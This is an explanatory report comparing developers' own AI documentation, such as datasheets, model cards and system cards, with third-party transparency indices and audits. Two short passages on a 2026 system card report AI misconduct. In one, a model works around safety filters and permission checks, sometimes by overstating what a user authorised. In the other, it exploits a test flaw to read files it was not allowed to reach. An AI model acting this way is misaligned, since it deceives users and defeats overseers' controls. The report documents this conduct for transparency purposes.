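# Developer Documentation and Third-Party Transparency for AI Systems Compared

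## What separates a developer's own documentation from transparency kept or checked by others?

Transparency in artificial intelligence (AI) means disclosing information about AI systems and the organisations that build them to people outside those organisations. Developers publish much of this information in documents about their own datasets and models. Researchers and auditors supply more by keeping records of systems they did not build, setting questions for developers, scoring the answers, or examining the systems directly.

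Most of the current debate concerns foundation models, which are large models that are trained on broad data and can support many different products. *Ecosystem Graphs* (Bommasani, Soylu and colleagues, 2023) traces one example from end to end. A group called LAION assembled a dataset, LAION-5B, from a scrape of the web, including photographs people had uploaded. Two German universities and the company RunwayML trained an image generator, Stable Diffusion, on a filtered version of that dataset. Stability AI then swapped one component of the model to make an editing tool and offered it to the public. Someone who uses the tool to try out furniture in a picture of a room has no contact with the people who filtered the data or trained the model, and can learn what they did only if somebody published a record of it. This lack of information can affect many products at once. In one week of March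 2023, companies announced more than a dozen products that depended on OpenAI's model GPT-4. In its technical report on the model, OpenAI withheld all detail about how it had built the training dataset.

### Documentation, evaluation and audit

Documentation is a written account of how a dataset, model or system was made, what its makers intend it for and what its limits are. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" broadly, for any work that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation running it. In practice, most evaluations give a model a set of tasks and report a score.

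Readers need documentation to interpret a test score. *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test for language models. Google compared its Gemini model with GPT-4 on this test, but Gemini had received 32 worked examples and a prompt to reason step by step, while GPT-4 had received five examples and no such prompt. Documentation also covers facts that no test of the finished model would reveal, such as who labelled the training data and under what conditions.

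Brundage and colleagues define an audit as a systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records, technology and claims by a qualified party, who then assures others that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. Auditing includes verification, which means confirming a specific claim. For the most capable AI systems, they advocate audits that also require the auditor to be independent of the developer and to have secure access to its unpublished information.

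In 2024 the developer AI21 Labs disclosed that training its model had taken 6 × 10²³ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps used to measure computing work, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025). Recording the figure inside the company was documentation, and publishing it was transparency. Winecoff and Bogen (2024), in *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation*, argue for distinguishing the two because a company can document a system thoroughly and release none of it, or release a document that omits what its internal papers contain. An evaluator who tested the model's answers would learn almost nothing about the figure, but an auditor could ask for the training logs and compare them with the declared total.

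### What accountability requires

People who call for disclosure often say that it will make developers accountable, but accountability can mean almost anything. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Bovens, a scholar of public administration writing about the European Union, complained that the term had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions". Bovens proposed a narrower meaning, in which accountability is a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can question and judge it, and the actor may face consequences.

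The actor can be a person or an organisation, and the forum can be a parliament, a court, an audit office, a professional body or even a journalist. The actor first informs the forum, the forum then questions the actor, and finally the forum judges. Bovens writes of "consequences" where others write of "sanctions", because an ombudsman with no power to punish may still obtain redress, and harsh public questioning can end a career without any formal penalty. One body may also judge while another imposes the consequences. An audit office that exposes waste usually cannot order anyone to stop it, so parliament presses the minister, who presses the agency.

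Scholars disagree about whether consequences belong in the definition of accountability. Some hold that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens replies that being held to account differs from volunteering information because consequences are possible, whether or not they follow. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) agrees in the case of AI: "If there is no sanction, then there is no accountability." The paper also describes a narrower position, held by the political scientist Staffan Lindberg, that only penalties for failing to answer properly count as part of accountability. Researchers who publicly mark a company down for withholding information impose a mild penalty of this kind. A company that answered every question and thereby revealed reckless conduct would pass Lindberg's test, and punishing the recklessness would be a separate matter for law or politics.

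A developer that publishes a document about its model on the day of release informs its readers, but it need not answer their questions, and readers who disapprove may be unable to do anything about it. The developer can also stop disclosing information, as AI21 Labs did when it gave its computing total in 2024 but not in 2025. By Bovens's standard, even the informing is incomplete, because an actor owes an account to a particular forum, while a voluntary publication is addressed to the public at large and covers only what its author chose to include. Bovens therefore treats transparency as a prerequisite for accountability, but not as accountability itself. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), which applies this framework to machine learning, also concludes that transparency is necessary but insufficient.

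A minister in a parliamentary system already has a forum to answer to, but an AI developer often has none with a comparable claim on its answers, so somebody has to create one. Kun suggests several candidates, including managers who review their own engineers, stakeholder groups that start audits and publicise the results, and regulators. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* adds the people whom a system harms, on the ground that anyone harmed by blameworthy conduct almost always has standing to demand an explanation. None of this gives the forum any power. Makers of networking equipment submit to compatibility tests because customers will not buy a Wi-Fi hotspot that doesn't work with their devices, but Kun judged in 2025 that neither market pressure nor law yet constrained AI developers as reliably.

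### Who keeps a document, and what it is for

Bommasani and colleagues compare their proposed transparency reports with earlier kinds of documentation. Datasheets, in which dataset creators describe their data, and model cards, which briefly describe a model's uses, results and limits, were designed mainly for developers to complete. Other people can create and maintain ecosystem cards, which record what a dataset, model or application depends on. They also observe that many of the earlier frameworks address AI researchers and aim to improve scientific practice, whereas a transparency report, in which a developer regularly answers a fixed list of questions, is meant to serve public accountability and risk management.

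The passage distinguishes documents by who maintains them and by their purpose, and they do not divide neatly into developers' work for science and outsiders' work for the public. A developer writes a transparency report about itself, but does so for public accountability. Outsiders can keep an ecosystem card, and its intended readers include AI researchers who want to know whether their benchmarks resemble what companies deploy, as well as investors looking for the next kind of product.

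Both distinctions are also loose. In *Ecosystem Graphs*, Bommasani and colleagues hoped that each major company would eventually appoint someone to keep its own entries current, which would put a developer in charge of part of a record that outsiders had designed. Readers can also use documentation for purposes its designers did not intend. *AI System Disclosures* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), treats datasheets and model cards as inputs to accountability, whatever their original audience. Winecoff and Bogen, who reviewed 37 proposed frameworks, found that documentation also serves a purpose inside companies. A compliance team may use it to check a planned product against the law, and engineers may reconsider a risk because they have to write about it, neither of which requires an outsider to see the document.

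### Five roles

It therefore helps to ask separately who sets the questions, who supplies the facts, who maintains the record, who checks it and who can act on it, because readers learn little from knowing only whether a developer or an outsider produced a document.

Whoever decides what a report must cover also decides what it can leave out. Social media companies largely chose the contents of their own transparency reports, and Bommasani and colleagues point out that this let them report what made them look good. They propose that people outside the companies draw up the list of what to report. NTIA likewise considers discretionary disclosure less useful for accountability than standard, regular disclosure. Auditors have a similar problem. If a company claims only that it thought about safety before releasing a system, an auditor can confirm the claim but learn almost nothing from it, so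 Brundage and colleagues want auditors to apply laws and industry standards as well.

Even when outsiders write the documentation, the facts nearly always come from the developer. The maintainers of the ecosystem cards accept only information with a public source. When a fact must exist but they cannot find it, such as the hardware used for training, they can only enter "unknown". When they have looked for something and found no sign that it exists, such as a channel for complaints, they enter "none". Wan and colleagues asked companies to submit reports for their index but had to gather the information themselves for six of the 13 companies they scored. Auditors can learn more because they see unpublished material, but they too depend on the developer to provide it. Brundage and colleagues write that, at the highest levels of assurance, the central difficulty is confirming that the company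 has left out nothing important.

Maintenance matters because AI systems keep changing. The maintainer decides when to correct an entry and whether readers can still see the old one. Even an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which each conclusion holds and to withdraw it when those conditions no longer apply.

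A third party can check what a developer disclosed without checking whether it is true. For example, someone maintaining an ecosystem card could check that AI21 Labs really had published the figure of 6 × 10²³ operations. A team compiling a transparency index, a score that counts how many defined items a company discloses, could check that the statement was specific enough to earn a point. Both checks could succeed even if the number were false. Verifying the number would require the company's records, and social media offers a discouraging precedent, since platforms that published reports rarely gave third parties enough access to validate them.

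The last role concerns consequences, in Bovens's sense. Wan and colleagues expect policymakers, journalists, clients, consumers and investors to use their index. A client can switch to another company and a journalist can embarrass one, but a regulator can impose a penalty only where the law provides for it. People with these powers may not have full access to the evidence. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full audit report to a company's board and executives, and sometimes to regulators, while everyone else might see a summary or a redacted version.

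The table compares five forms of transparency by these roles, following their designers' descriptions.

| Form | Who sets the questions | Who supplies the facts | Who maintains the record | Who checks it | Who can act on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | Researchers wrote the template; the developer decides how much of it to answer | The developer | The developer | No outside checker by design | Researchers, and companies deciding whether to use the model |
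| Ecosystem card | The researchers who designed the card | Public sources, often the developer's own | The research team and outside contributors | A vetted maintainer, against the cited source | Developers, investors, auditors, policymakers and users |
| Transparency report | Outside researchers, through a fixed list of indicators | The developer | The developer | Outsiders, only if they have enough access | The public, customers and governments |
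| Transparency index | The index team, after outside review | The developer, or the index team from public information | The index team | The index team, for disclosure against each indicator | Policymakers, journalists, clients, consumers and investors |
| Audit | The auditor, using the company's claims, laws and standards | The developer, through non-public access, and the auditor's own tests | The auditor | The auditor, against evidence from inside the company | The board, executives and regulators; customers and insurers through what the auditor or company publishes |

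## What do datasheets, model cards and system cards record, and whom were they written for?

Most of the formats developers use to document their own work date from 2018. Researchers and companies were then sharing datasets and trained models with little written description, and several research groups proposed standard documents to accompany them. Datasheets described data, model cards trained models, and FactSheets AI services. System cards came later and describe a model together with the safeguards around it.

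### Datasheets for datasets

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018; final journal version 2021) takes its idea from electronics, where manufacturers supply every component, however simple, with a datasheet giving its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Engineers need this information because real capacitors differ from the textbook capacitor in various ways, and a difference that is harmless in one circuit may matter a great deal in another. People likewise build datasets into larger systems, and a flaw in the data can spread through the whole system.

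The electronics industry also has standards for how manufacturers make and test components, which the International Electrotechnical Commission sets with the help of close to 20,000 experts. Component datasheets complement those standards. Machine learning lacked such standards, so dataset creators could borrow the datasheet format but had no agreed tests to report.

The proposed datasheet has seven groups of questions, which roughly follow the life of a dataset. These are samples, in shortened form:

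- **Motivation:** Who created the dataset, on whose behalf, and who paid for it?
- **Composition:** Is the dataset a sample from a larger set, and if so, how did its creators check that it is representative?
- **Collection process:** Who collected the data, and how much did they earn? If the data concern people, did those people know and consent?
- **Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling:** Did the creators keep the raw data as well as the processed version?
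- **Uses:** Are there tasks for which nobody should use the dataset?
- **Distribution:** Will outsiders receive the dataset, and under what licence?
- **Maintenance:** Will the creators correct errors or delete entries, and how will they tell users?

Gebru and colleagues designed datasheets mainly for the people who create datasets and the people who use them. They recommend that creators read all the questions before collecting any data, so that they can spot problems while they can still change the plan, and then answer each group of questions as they reach that stage. Users can consult the datasheet when choosing data. If it shows that each document was reduced to a "bag of words", which discards word order, a researcher who studies word order knows to look elsewhere. A researcher who cannot get the dataset may still be able to build a similar one from the description. The paper also mentions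 policymakers, consumer advocates and the people whose data the dataset contains as others who might benefit.

Gebru and colleagues revised the datasheet questions for about a year, partly by watching product teams at two large American technology companies try to answer them. An early draft put legal and ethical questions in a separate group, which the product teams tended to avoid, so the researchers spread those questions among the other groups. After advice from outside lawyers, they also stopped asking whether a dataset complied with regulations and asked instead for facts relevant to compliance. These changes made developers more likely to answer, but they also let a company complete the datasheet without stating that it had followed the law.

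### The nine sections of a model card

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), presented at a conference in January 2019, proposed a one- to two-page document to accompany trained models. The researchers were concerned that developers had released models with serious errors that were discovered only when they harmed people. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face, and a buyer could not have learned of this problem from the documentation for such systems.

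To show how a card might look, the team filled one in for a model that detects smiles in photographs.

| Section | What the developer should record | Entry for the smile detector |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Who built the model and when; its version, type, training method and licence; a contact address | Researchers at Google and the University of Toronto, 2018, version 1; a neural network first trained to recognise faces |
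| Intended use | Main uses and users, and uses outside the model's scope | Adding cartoon smiles, describing images for blind people, finding smiling photographs; unsuitable for detecting emotion |
| Factors | Groups, equipment and surroundings that could affect performance, and which of them the developer tested | Possible factors include age, gender, race, skin type, camera and lighting; tested for age and gender |
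| Metrics | Measures of performance, reasons for choosing them, decision thresholds and uncertainty | Four error rates, with 95% confidence intervals |
| Evaluation data | The test datasets, why the developer chose them and how it prepared them | The test portion of CelebA, a public set of celebrity photographs |
| Training data | The same details where possible, or at least the mix of groups in the data | The training portion of CelebA |
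| Quantitative analyses | Results for each factor and for combinations of factors | Error rates by age and gender |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, risks, possible harms and what the developer did about them | The photographs show public figures, and the team inferred nothing new about them |
| Caveats and recommendations | Remaining concerns, such as groups missing from the tests | No results by race or skin type; only two gender categories |

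Mitchell and colleagues named a wide range of readers for model cards, including model developers, software engineers, organisations deciding whether to adopt a model, policymakers, and people affected by a model, who might use the card to seek a remedy. Bommasani and colleagues are right that many documentation frameworks address AI researchers, but model cards had public purposes from the start. The contents suit some of these readers better than others. A person harmed by a model could use the contact address, but would probably need help understanding a chart of error rates.

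### Disaggregated evaluation

The main technical demand in the model card proposal is disaggregated evaluation, or reporting a model's results separately for different groups and conditions. Mitchell and colleagues ask for "unitary" results, which split the test data by one factor such as age, and "intersectional" results, which split it by two or more factors at once.

An overall average can hide a large failure for a group that makes up a small part of the test data. Gebru and colleagues cite a study of three commercial systems that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. The systems were almost perfect for lighter-skinned men, but their error rates for darker-skinned women reached 33%. If darker-skinned women made up a tenth of a test set, and a system misjudged 33% of them and nobody else, its overall error rate would be only 3.3%.

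Splitting the results by one factor at a time may not be enough. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of a failed 1976 lawsuit in which Emma DeGraffenreid alleged that General Motors discriminated against Black women. The judges observed that the company employed many women and many Black people. But the women were white secretaries and the Black employees were men in factory jobs, so counting the two groups separately concealed the absence of Black women.

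For the smile detector, the team reported four error rates. Let TP be the number of smiling faces that the detector correctly labels as smiling and FN the number it misses. Let TN be the number of unsmiling faces that it labels correctly and FP the number that it wrongly labels as smiling. Then:

- False positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of unsmiling faces that the detector labels as smiling.
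- False negative rate = FN / (FN + TP), the share of smiling faces that it misses.
- False discovery rate = FP / (FP + TP), the share of its "smiling" labels that are wrong.
- False omission rate = FN / (FN + TN), the share of its "not smiling" labels that are wrong.

The card reports all four error rates as between 4% and 14%, which might be acceptable for an app that sorts photographs. The breakdown by group shows that the false discovery rate was much higher for older men than for any other group, meaning that the detector was more often wrong when it labelled them as smiling. Men as a whole had a higher false negative rate, so the detector also missed more of their real smiles. Mitchell and colleagues concluded that the model might not suit a diverse audience and that further training on pictures of older men could help.

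The rates measure different things, and one alone is easy to misread. Suppose a detector misses 10% of smiles and wrongly labels 10% of unsmiling faces as smiling, whatever the person's age. If 50 of 100 people are smiling, it labels 50 faces as smiling and is wrong about 5 of them, a false discovery rate of 10%. If only 20 are smiling, it labels 26 faces as smiling and is wrong about 8, and the rate rises to 31%. A high false discovery rate for older men could therefore mean that the detector works badly on their faces, that they smile less often in the photographs, or both. The choice of rate also depends on whose interests are at stake. Mitchell and colleagues point out that people who run a surveillance system may care most about the faces it misses, while the people under surveillance may care most about false matches.

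Their other example was a model from Perspective API, a service for moderators that scores how "toxic" a comment is likely to seem. The team tested it on artificial sentences, swapping one identity term for another, and measured how well it separated toxic from harmless comments for each term. The first version did badly on several terms, especially "lesbian", "gay" and "homosexual", and the fifth did much better. Mitchell and colleagues used this to argue that developers should issue a new card with every release.

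Developers can disaggregate results only by groups that are labelled in the data. Earlier research had found large errors in face analysis for some skin types, yet the smile detector's card has no results for skin type because the photographs weren't labelled with it. The template calls for developers to list the factors that probably matter alongside those they tested and to explain any difference, so a reader of the card can at least see that skin type was not tested.

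### FactSheets

*FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues at IBM Research, 2018) borrows from product regulation rather than electronics. In many industries, suppliers issue their own declarations of conformity, standard documents that describe a product's origin and the safety and performance tests it has undergone. The law often does not require them. *FactSheets* proposes that providers of AI services issue similar documents for their customers, with entries on purpose, performance, safety, security and provenance. A FactSheet can also record whether the datasets behind a service have datasheets.

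### From model card to system card

The smile detector did one thing, so its developers could list its uses and test it on them. A modern language model can write software, answer medical questions or operate a computer. Its behaviour also depends partly on filters and instructions that the developer adds after training, so developers now describe systems as well as models. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published on 1 September, covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which have identical weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. A description of the trained model alone would not distinguish the two products. Fable is open to general users and has safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted people and organisations.

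This card is about 210 pages long, roughly a hundred times the length Mitchell and colleagues intended. Much of the added material concerns severe risks. Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, commits the company to testing its models against thresholds for catastrophic risk and publishing the findings. Those findings take up 31 pages of the card. For example, Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Another 14 pages cover cybersecurity.

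The longest part, at 49 pages, is about alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developer intends. It draws on tests and on records of how the model behaved when Anthropic's staff used it. In fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored, Anthropic found the model working around safety filters or permission checks, sometimes by overstating what a user had authorised. The company also raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", because recent incidents had made it less certain. Another 27 pages are about the model's welfare, which the 2019 template did not cover, and 40 are about its capabilities.

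The card has much less on how Anthropic built the model. The section on training fills less than a page. It describes the data as a proprietary mix of public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models, and states that the company's web crawler respects site owners' requests not to be crawled. It does not give the model's size or architecture, or break down the training data by group, language or source. The card refers to fair-pay standards for the people who label data and test the model, but does not give their pay rates, which Gebru and colleagues ask dataset creators to report.

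Anthropic has taken this approach with other releases. *Behold Mythos!*, published by the education company DeepLearning.AI in June 2026, listed the previous Mythos model's parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed. Anthropic introduced the next version in November in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Mowshowitz's newsletter review of its system card, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), found no meaningful change in the training section. OpenAI's cards have a similar balance. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the section on data and training begins on page 6 and the next section on page 7, while 28 pages cover how well people can monitor the model's reasoning and actions.

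Two other parts of the 2019 template are now less prominent. Mitchell and colleagues asked for a model's main intended uses, its intended users and the uses outside its scope. Anthropic describes Fable as being for general use and refers readers to a separate policy for what it prohibits. The demographic breakdown is also no longer central. Fable's card has sections on political even-handedness, a standard test for social bias and performance in different languages, but none of its headings mentions results by age, sex or skin type. This is partly because a language model usually has no photograph of the person it is dealing with. But a hospital or employer checking whether the model serves some groups worse than others would find less help than the template's designers intended.

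Model cards have allowed developers to withhold details of their training data from the start. Mitchell and colleagues accepted that developers might be unable to describe proprietary training data, and wrote that nobody should treat the card as a demand for trade secrets. Their own card for the toxicity model lists its training data as proprietary. But it still tells readers more than they can learn about the individual sources of Claude's training data, because it names Wikipedia and *The New York Times* among the sources of the comments and gives the definition of "toxic" that the labellers used.

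Anthropic's introduction does not name the card's intended readers. Customers can use the cost comparisons and benchmark scores, and safety researchers can study the alignment results. Anthropic also connects its risk assessments to a compliance framework for laws in California and the European Union. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of OpenAI's November card, suggests another purpose for much of the material, which has to be there "in case something goes wrong" and which an experienced reader can skip.

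### Why have the developer write it?

Only the developer knows many of the facts that these documents record. An outsider can count the images in a public dataset but cannot tell from them what the creators removed, how they chose the sample or whether anyone consented. Gebru and colleagues wrote the two example datasheets in *Datasheets for Datasets* for datasets that other people had made, one of face photographs and one of text for studying sentiment. They picked these two largely because the creators had already documented them unusually well. With an ordinary dataset, they would have had to leave many answers blank.

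The same applies to system cards. Anthropic tested a version of its model that had no safeguards and that the public cannot use, and it monitored its own employees' sessions. An outside partner found the model exploiting a flaw in a test environment to read files it was not supposed to reach, so outsiders can discover important things too. But outsiders could not have calculated how often the model evaded controls inside the company.

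Another argument for documentation is that writing it can improve the product. Gebru and colleagues opposed automating datasheets because a program that filled in the answers would spare the creators from thinking about them. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) likewise treats the nine sections of a model card as a way to encourage responsible practice during development. Neither founding proposal measured whether documentation changed what developers built. The toxicity example offers limited support because users had noticed that the first version handled some identity terms badly, and the developers had corrected the model, before the card was written. Mitchell and colleagues could only suggest that a card at launch might have exposed the problem sooner.

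Researchers need documentation to choose data that suits their question, reuse it without breaking its terms, and repeat one another's experiments. They need details that may seem trivial to anyone else, such as which images a team dropped before testing or whether a published score is the average of several runs. Creators often neglect these details. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) found that creators in public repositories wrote most fully about a dataset's uses and least fully about its collection and processing, which outsiders have the most trouble reconstructing.

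Documentation also takes the developer staff time, and Gebru and colleagues warn that a datasheet may reveal proprietary information or create legal risk. So the company that knows the most has reasons to leave things out.

### Free answers and no checker

The designers of these forms deliberately left the answers open. Gebru and colleagues worded their questions to discourage yes-or-no answers, told creators to skip whatever did not apply, and expected organisations to rewrite the questions for their own work. This makes sense if the aim is to make people think, since a creator can tick a box about consent without recalling what the participants agreed to. A later template, *Data Cards* (2022), has fixed options for some items, such as whether a dataset is for monitoring, research or production, and space for free text on others.

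Open-ended answers make these documents hard to compare. Mitchell and colleagues hoped that buyers would compare model cards, but they let developers choose the metrics, the groups and the test data. They also doubted that anyone could soon standardise the cards enough to prevent misleading results. System cards still have this problem. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra as "High" for biological and chemical capabilities, on a scale that also includes "Critical". Anthropic places Mythos 5.1 above its "CB-1" threshold and below "CB-2". Each company defines its own thresholds and chooses its own tests, so a reader cannot tell from the ratings which model would be more useful to someone making a weapon.

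Even within one company, a card may be hard to understand without the earlier ones. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), for the model GPT-5.2, describes the safety measures as largely the same as those in two earlier cards, so a reader who wants the details has to read all three.

Nobody has to check the answers either. Gebru and colleagues wrote that a datasheet is not proof of what a dataset contains. Mitchell and colleagues wrote that a model card's accuracy "relies on the integrity of the creator(s)", and they recommended outside audits as well. They also wanted developers to include public test data so that others could repeat at least some of the tests. Anyone with the smile detector and the CelebA photographs, for example, could have done so.

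Readers of a system card can do less of this for themselves. Anthropic ran most of the tests of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in-house, some on its own private test suites, and many of them on Mythos, which most readers cannot use. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, also tested how far the model could automate AI research. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra has sections on evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a safety laboratory. These outside groups tested the models directly, but each developer still decided what its card would contain.

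## How completely do developers fill in their own documentation?

Developers usually describe how they trained a model but leave out much of what a stranger would need to decide whether to use it. The best evidence comes from Hugging Face, a website where anyone can publish a model for others to download. The site displays each model's description file as a "Model card" and offers a template for it, but nobody checks its contents before publication.

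### Cards on Hugging Face

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) covers all 74,970 models on the site on 1 October 2022. Only 32,111 (43%) had a card, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The researchers used a program to search each card for words that signal a particular section, such as "CO2" for environmental impact. The table shows how often the program found five of the sections.

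| Section | All 32,111 cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

These rates measure only whether a section exists. Fewer than a third of the limitations sections discussed weaknesses in the data, and a similar share discussed those in the model. Evaluation sections tended to give one result for the whole test set, with no breakdown by group. Training sections were becoming more common, while most others were becoming rarer. Environmental impact sections were also increasing, but mainly because software that builds models automatically had generated about 85% of them.

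More models have cards now, partly because of automation. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) counted 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found cards for 67% of them, with a median length of 238 words. Many of the models are derivatives, adapted from existing models, and about 30% of derivatives have cards with text stating that software generated them. On average, the original model's card is about twice as long as the derivative's. Further training can change how a model behaves, so a user of the derivative cannot rely on the original's card alone.

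Popular models have fuller cards, but these often lack the same kinds of information. In *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026) selected 48 cards of at least 1,000 words from the site's most popular models. All 48 described the model's intended uses, but 19 named no unsuitable uses, 27 gave no contact details, and 44 had none of the intersectional results that Mitchell and colleagues asked for.

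Estimates vary with the sample and with what the researchers count. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found evaluation metrics in more than 90% of 100 cards, compared with 15% in the earlier study. Differing definitions probably explain part of the gap, since a card can mention an accuracy score without having an evaluation section. In *Learning From the Best* (2026), 12 of 18 popular cards explicitly covered intended uses, limitations, risks or misuse. *AdaQE-CG* (Zhang, Sattari and colleagues, 2026) found almost nothing about safety or ethics across 123,013 cards for models with an associated research paper. Cards for text-generation models, by far the most common kind, tended to be less complete than the others.

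Reading the cards by hand produces similar results. In *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023) checked 132 documents for 22 kinds of information and found that 18 were missing from more than half. About a third discussed ethics or bias, and fewer than a tenth backed the discussion with a measurement. One company wrote that it had tried to avoid bias by leaving out demographic data, but did not explain what it had left out or whether this had worked. Hugging Face cards contained about as much information as model descriptions elsewhere that never mentioned model cards, so the "model card" label had apparently made little difference.

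### Does a fuller card attract more users?

If fuller cards attracted more users, developers would have a selfish reason to write them. Liang and colleagues tested whether they do by adding detailed cards to 42 popular models that had no card or a card of 100 words or fewer. One of the researchers, who worked at Hugging Face, wrote the cards and uploaded them in two batches in November 2022. The team compared the models' downloads in the three weeks before and after with downloads of 92 similar models whose cards they left unchanged.

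They used a method called difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change in the treated group:

Effect = (treated after − treated before) − (comparison after − comparison before)

The subtraction removes anything that affects both groups equally, such as a general rise in site traffic. The researchers also divided each model's downloads by its earlier average so that a few very popular models would not dominate the result.

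Downloads of the 26 models in the first batch rose by 2.2%, against 2.4% in the comparison group, so the cards had no visible effect. Downloads of the 16 models in the second batch rose by 29% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while the comparison group did not change significantly. Liang and colleagues suggest that the American Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. But Thanksgiving fell on 24 November that year, within three weeks of both uploads, and any general drop in traffic should also have appeared in the comparison group. The results suggest that a detailed card can attract users to some models, but one positive result from 16 models is weak evidence.

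The experiment also cannot show whether people used the models more wisely. A card that clearly states a model's faults might deter people the model doesn't suit, which would look like a failure in the data. The experiment cannot show whether writing a card makes a developer more careful either, because someone else wrote these cards. Because the team added whole cards, it is unclear which sections mattered to users. A developer who wanted only downloads might do just as well with clear instructions and no section on limitations.

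### What developers find difficult

For *Navigating Uncertainties*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 people in the United States and the European Union who had documented generative models on open platforms. Most had adapted existing models, and two had worked on foundation models. The interviewees knew about the templates but were often unsure what to write, how to measure it and whose job it was.

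Most of these developers assumed that their readers were other programmers who wanted to run the model. One developer's team had removed material from its training data at the owners' request and tried to provoke harmful outputs from the model. The team described this work in its card but got little response from readers. Another developer had never received comments on a section about bias. This helps explain the pattern on Hugging Face, since developers hear from the readers who use instructions and training details, but the people whom warnings serve may never contact them.

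Measurement was difficult because a language model has so many uses that several interviewees thought it impossible to list them. One had built a model for writing stories and found no suitable standard test, so its card had no benchmark results. Others reported whatever was easiest to measure, or what developers of rival models had reported.

Responsibility was unclear because many people contribute to one model. One interviewee saw no need to report gender bias because the training dataset was public and somebody else might be examining it. A developer who adapts a model can leave the question to whoever built the original, who can leave it to the people who use the adapted version. Another interviewee's team pasted the same disclaimer into every card.

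The interviewees also felt competing pressures. At one company, product managers helped decide how the card presented the model. A developer at a start-up that sold efficient models admitted putting efficiency measures ahead of tests for bias or false statements. Another interviewee asked, "why would anyone want to share their weaknesses". Thirteen interviews are too few to show how common these attitudes are, and people who agree to discuss documentation for an hour probably care about it more than most.

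### Late and missing cards

Large companies have more staff for this work, but they have also released important models without a card. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but didn't publish a model card until April. It told TechCrunch that the March release was experimental and that documentation would follow when the model became generally available. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model.

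Both explanations depend on a label the company chose itself. People could already use Gemini 2.5 Pro while Google called it experimental, and they needed to know its limits as much then as a month later. OpenAI's reason is better if a model adds no dangerous abilities beyond those of models the company has already described. But readers would need test results to confirm that, and a short card could have supplied them. The GPT-5.2 card is a compromise of this kind, since it refers to earlier cards.

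Chinese developers usually don't publish safety results for their models. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) summarises a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which reviewed 857 models that nine leading companies released between 2021 and September 2026. SemiAnalysis could match a published safety result to only 31 models, and nine of those results were available by the day of release. It found no safety disclosure for 813. The count shows how little the public can learn about these models, but not how carefully the companies tested them, since they may have run tests privately. It also includes models from 2021, when few developers anywhere published such tests.

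### Are the reasons for withholding good ones?

Developers and their defenders usually justify gaps in documentation by citing cost, competition, legal liability or security. Each reason is sound for some items and weak for others.

The work involved explains little of what is missing from ordinary cards. The Hugging Face employee in the download experiment needed about 40 minutes per card, and the cards averaged nearly 600 words. Adding a contact address or a list of unsuitable uses takes much less time. Testing takes more work, especially when it requires labelled data, but a developer who has not run a test can say so in one sentence, and readers will then know not to assume a good result.

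The argument that disclosure helps competitors is strongest for training data and methods. One person whom Tang and colleagues interviewed feared that releasing a dataset would help rivals build a competing product, and a detailed account of how a company selects, filters and mixes its data could do the same. Publishing error rates would not help rivals in this way. A rival that learned a smile detector often fails on older men could mention this in its advertising, but could not use it to build a better detector. The company would lose sales, which gives it a reason to keep quiet but does not make the error rate a trade secret. The pay rates of data labellers and the uses for which a model is unsuitable also reveal little about how to build it.

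Some items, such as the total computing used in training, fall between these cases. Rivals can use that total to estimate how much a company spent, but not what it did with the money. AI21 Labs published its total in 2024, so at least one company judged the risk acceptable at the time.

Some developers withhold information because they fear liability, and they may be right to. One interviewee had trained a model on copyrighted material and worried about legal trouble from distributing it. Tang and colleagues found that developers in this position might give the size of a dataset but withhold details that could reveal a violation. Copyright holders have a legitimate interest in those details and would need them to complain. Withholding them protects the developer at the copyright holder's expense, so liability is a poor reason for the public to accept.

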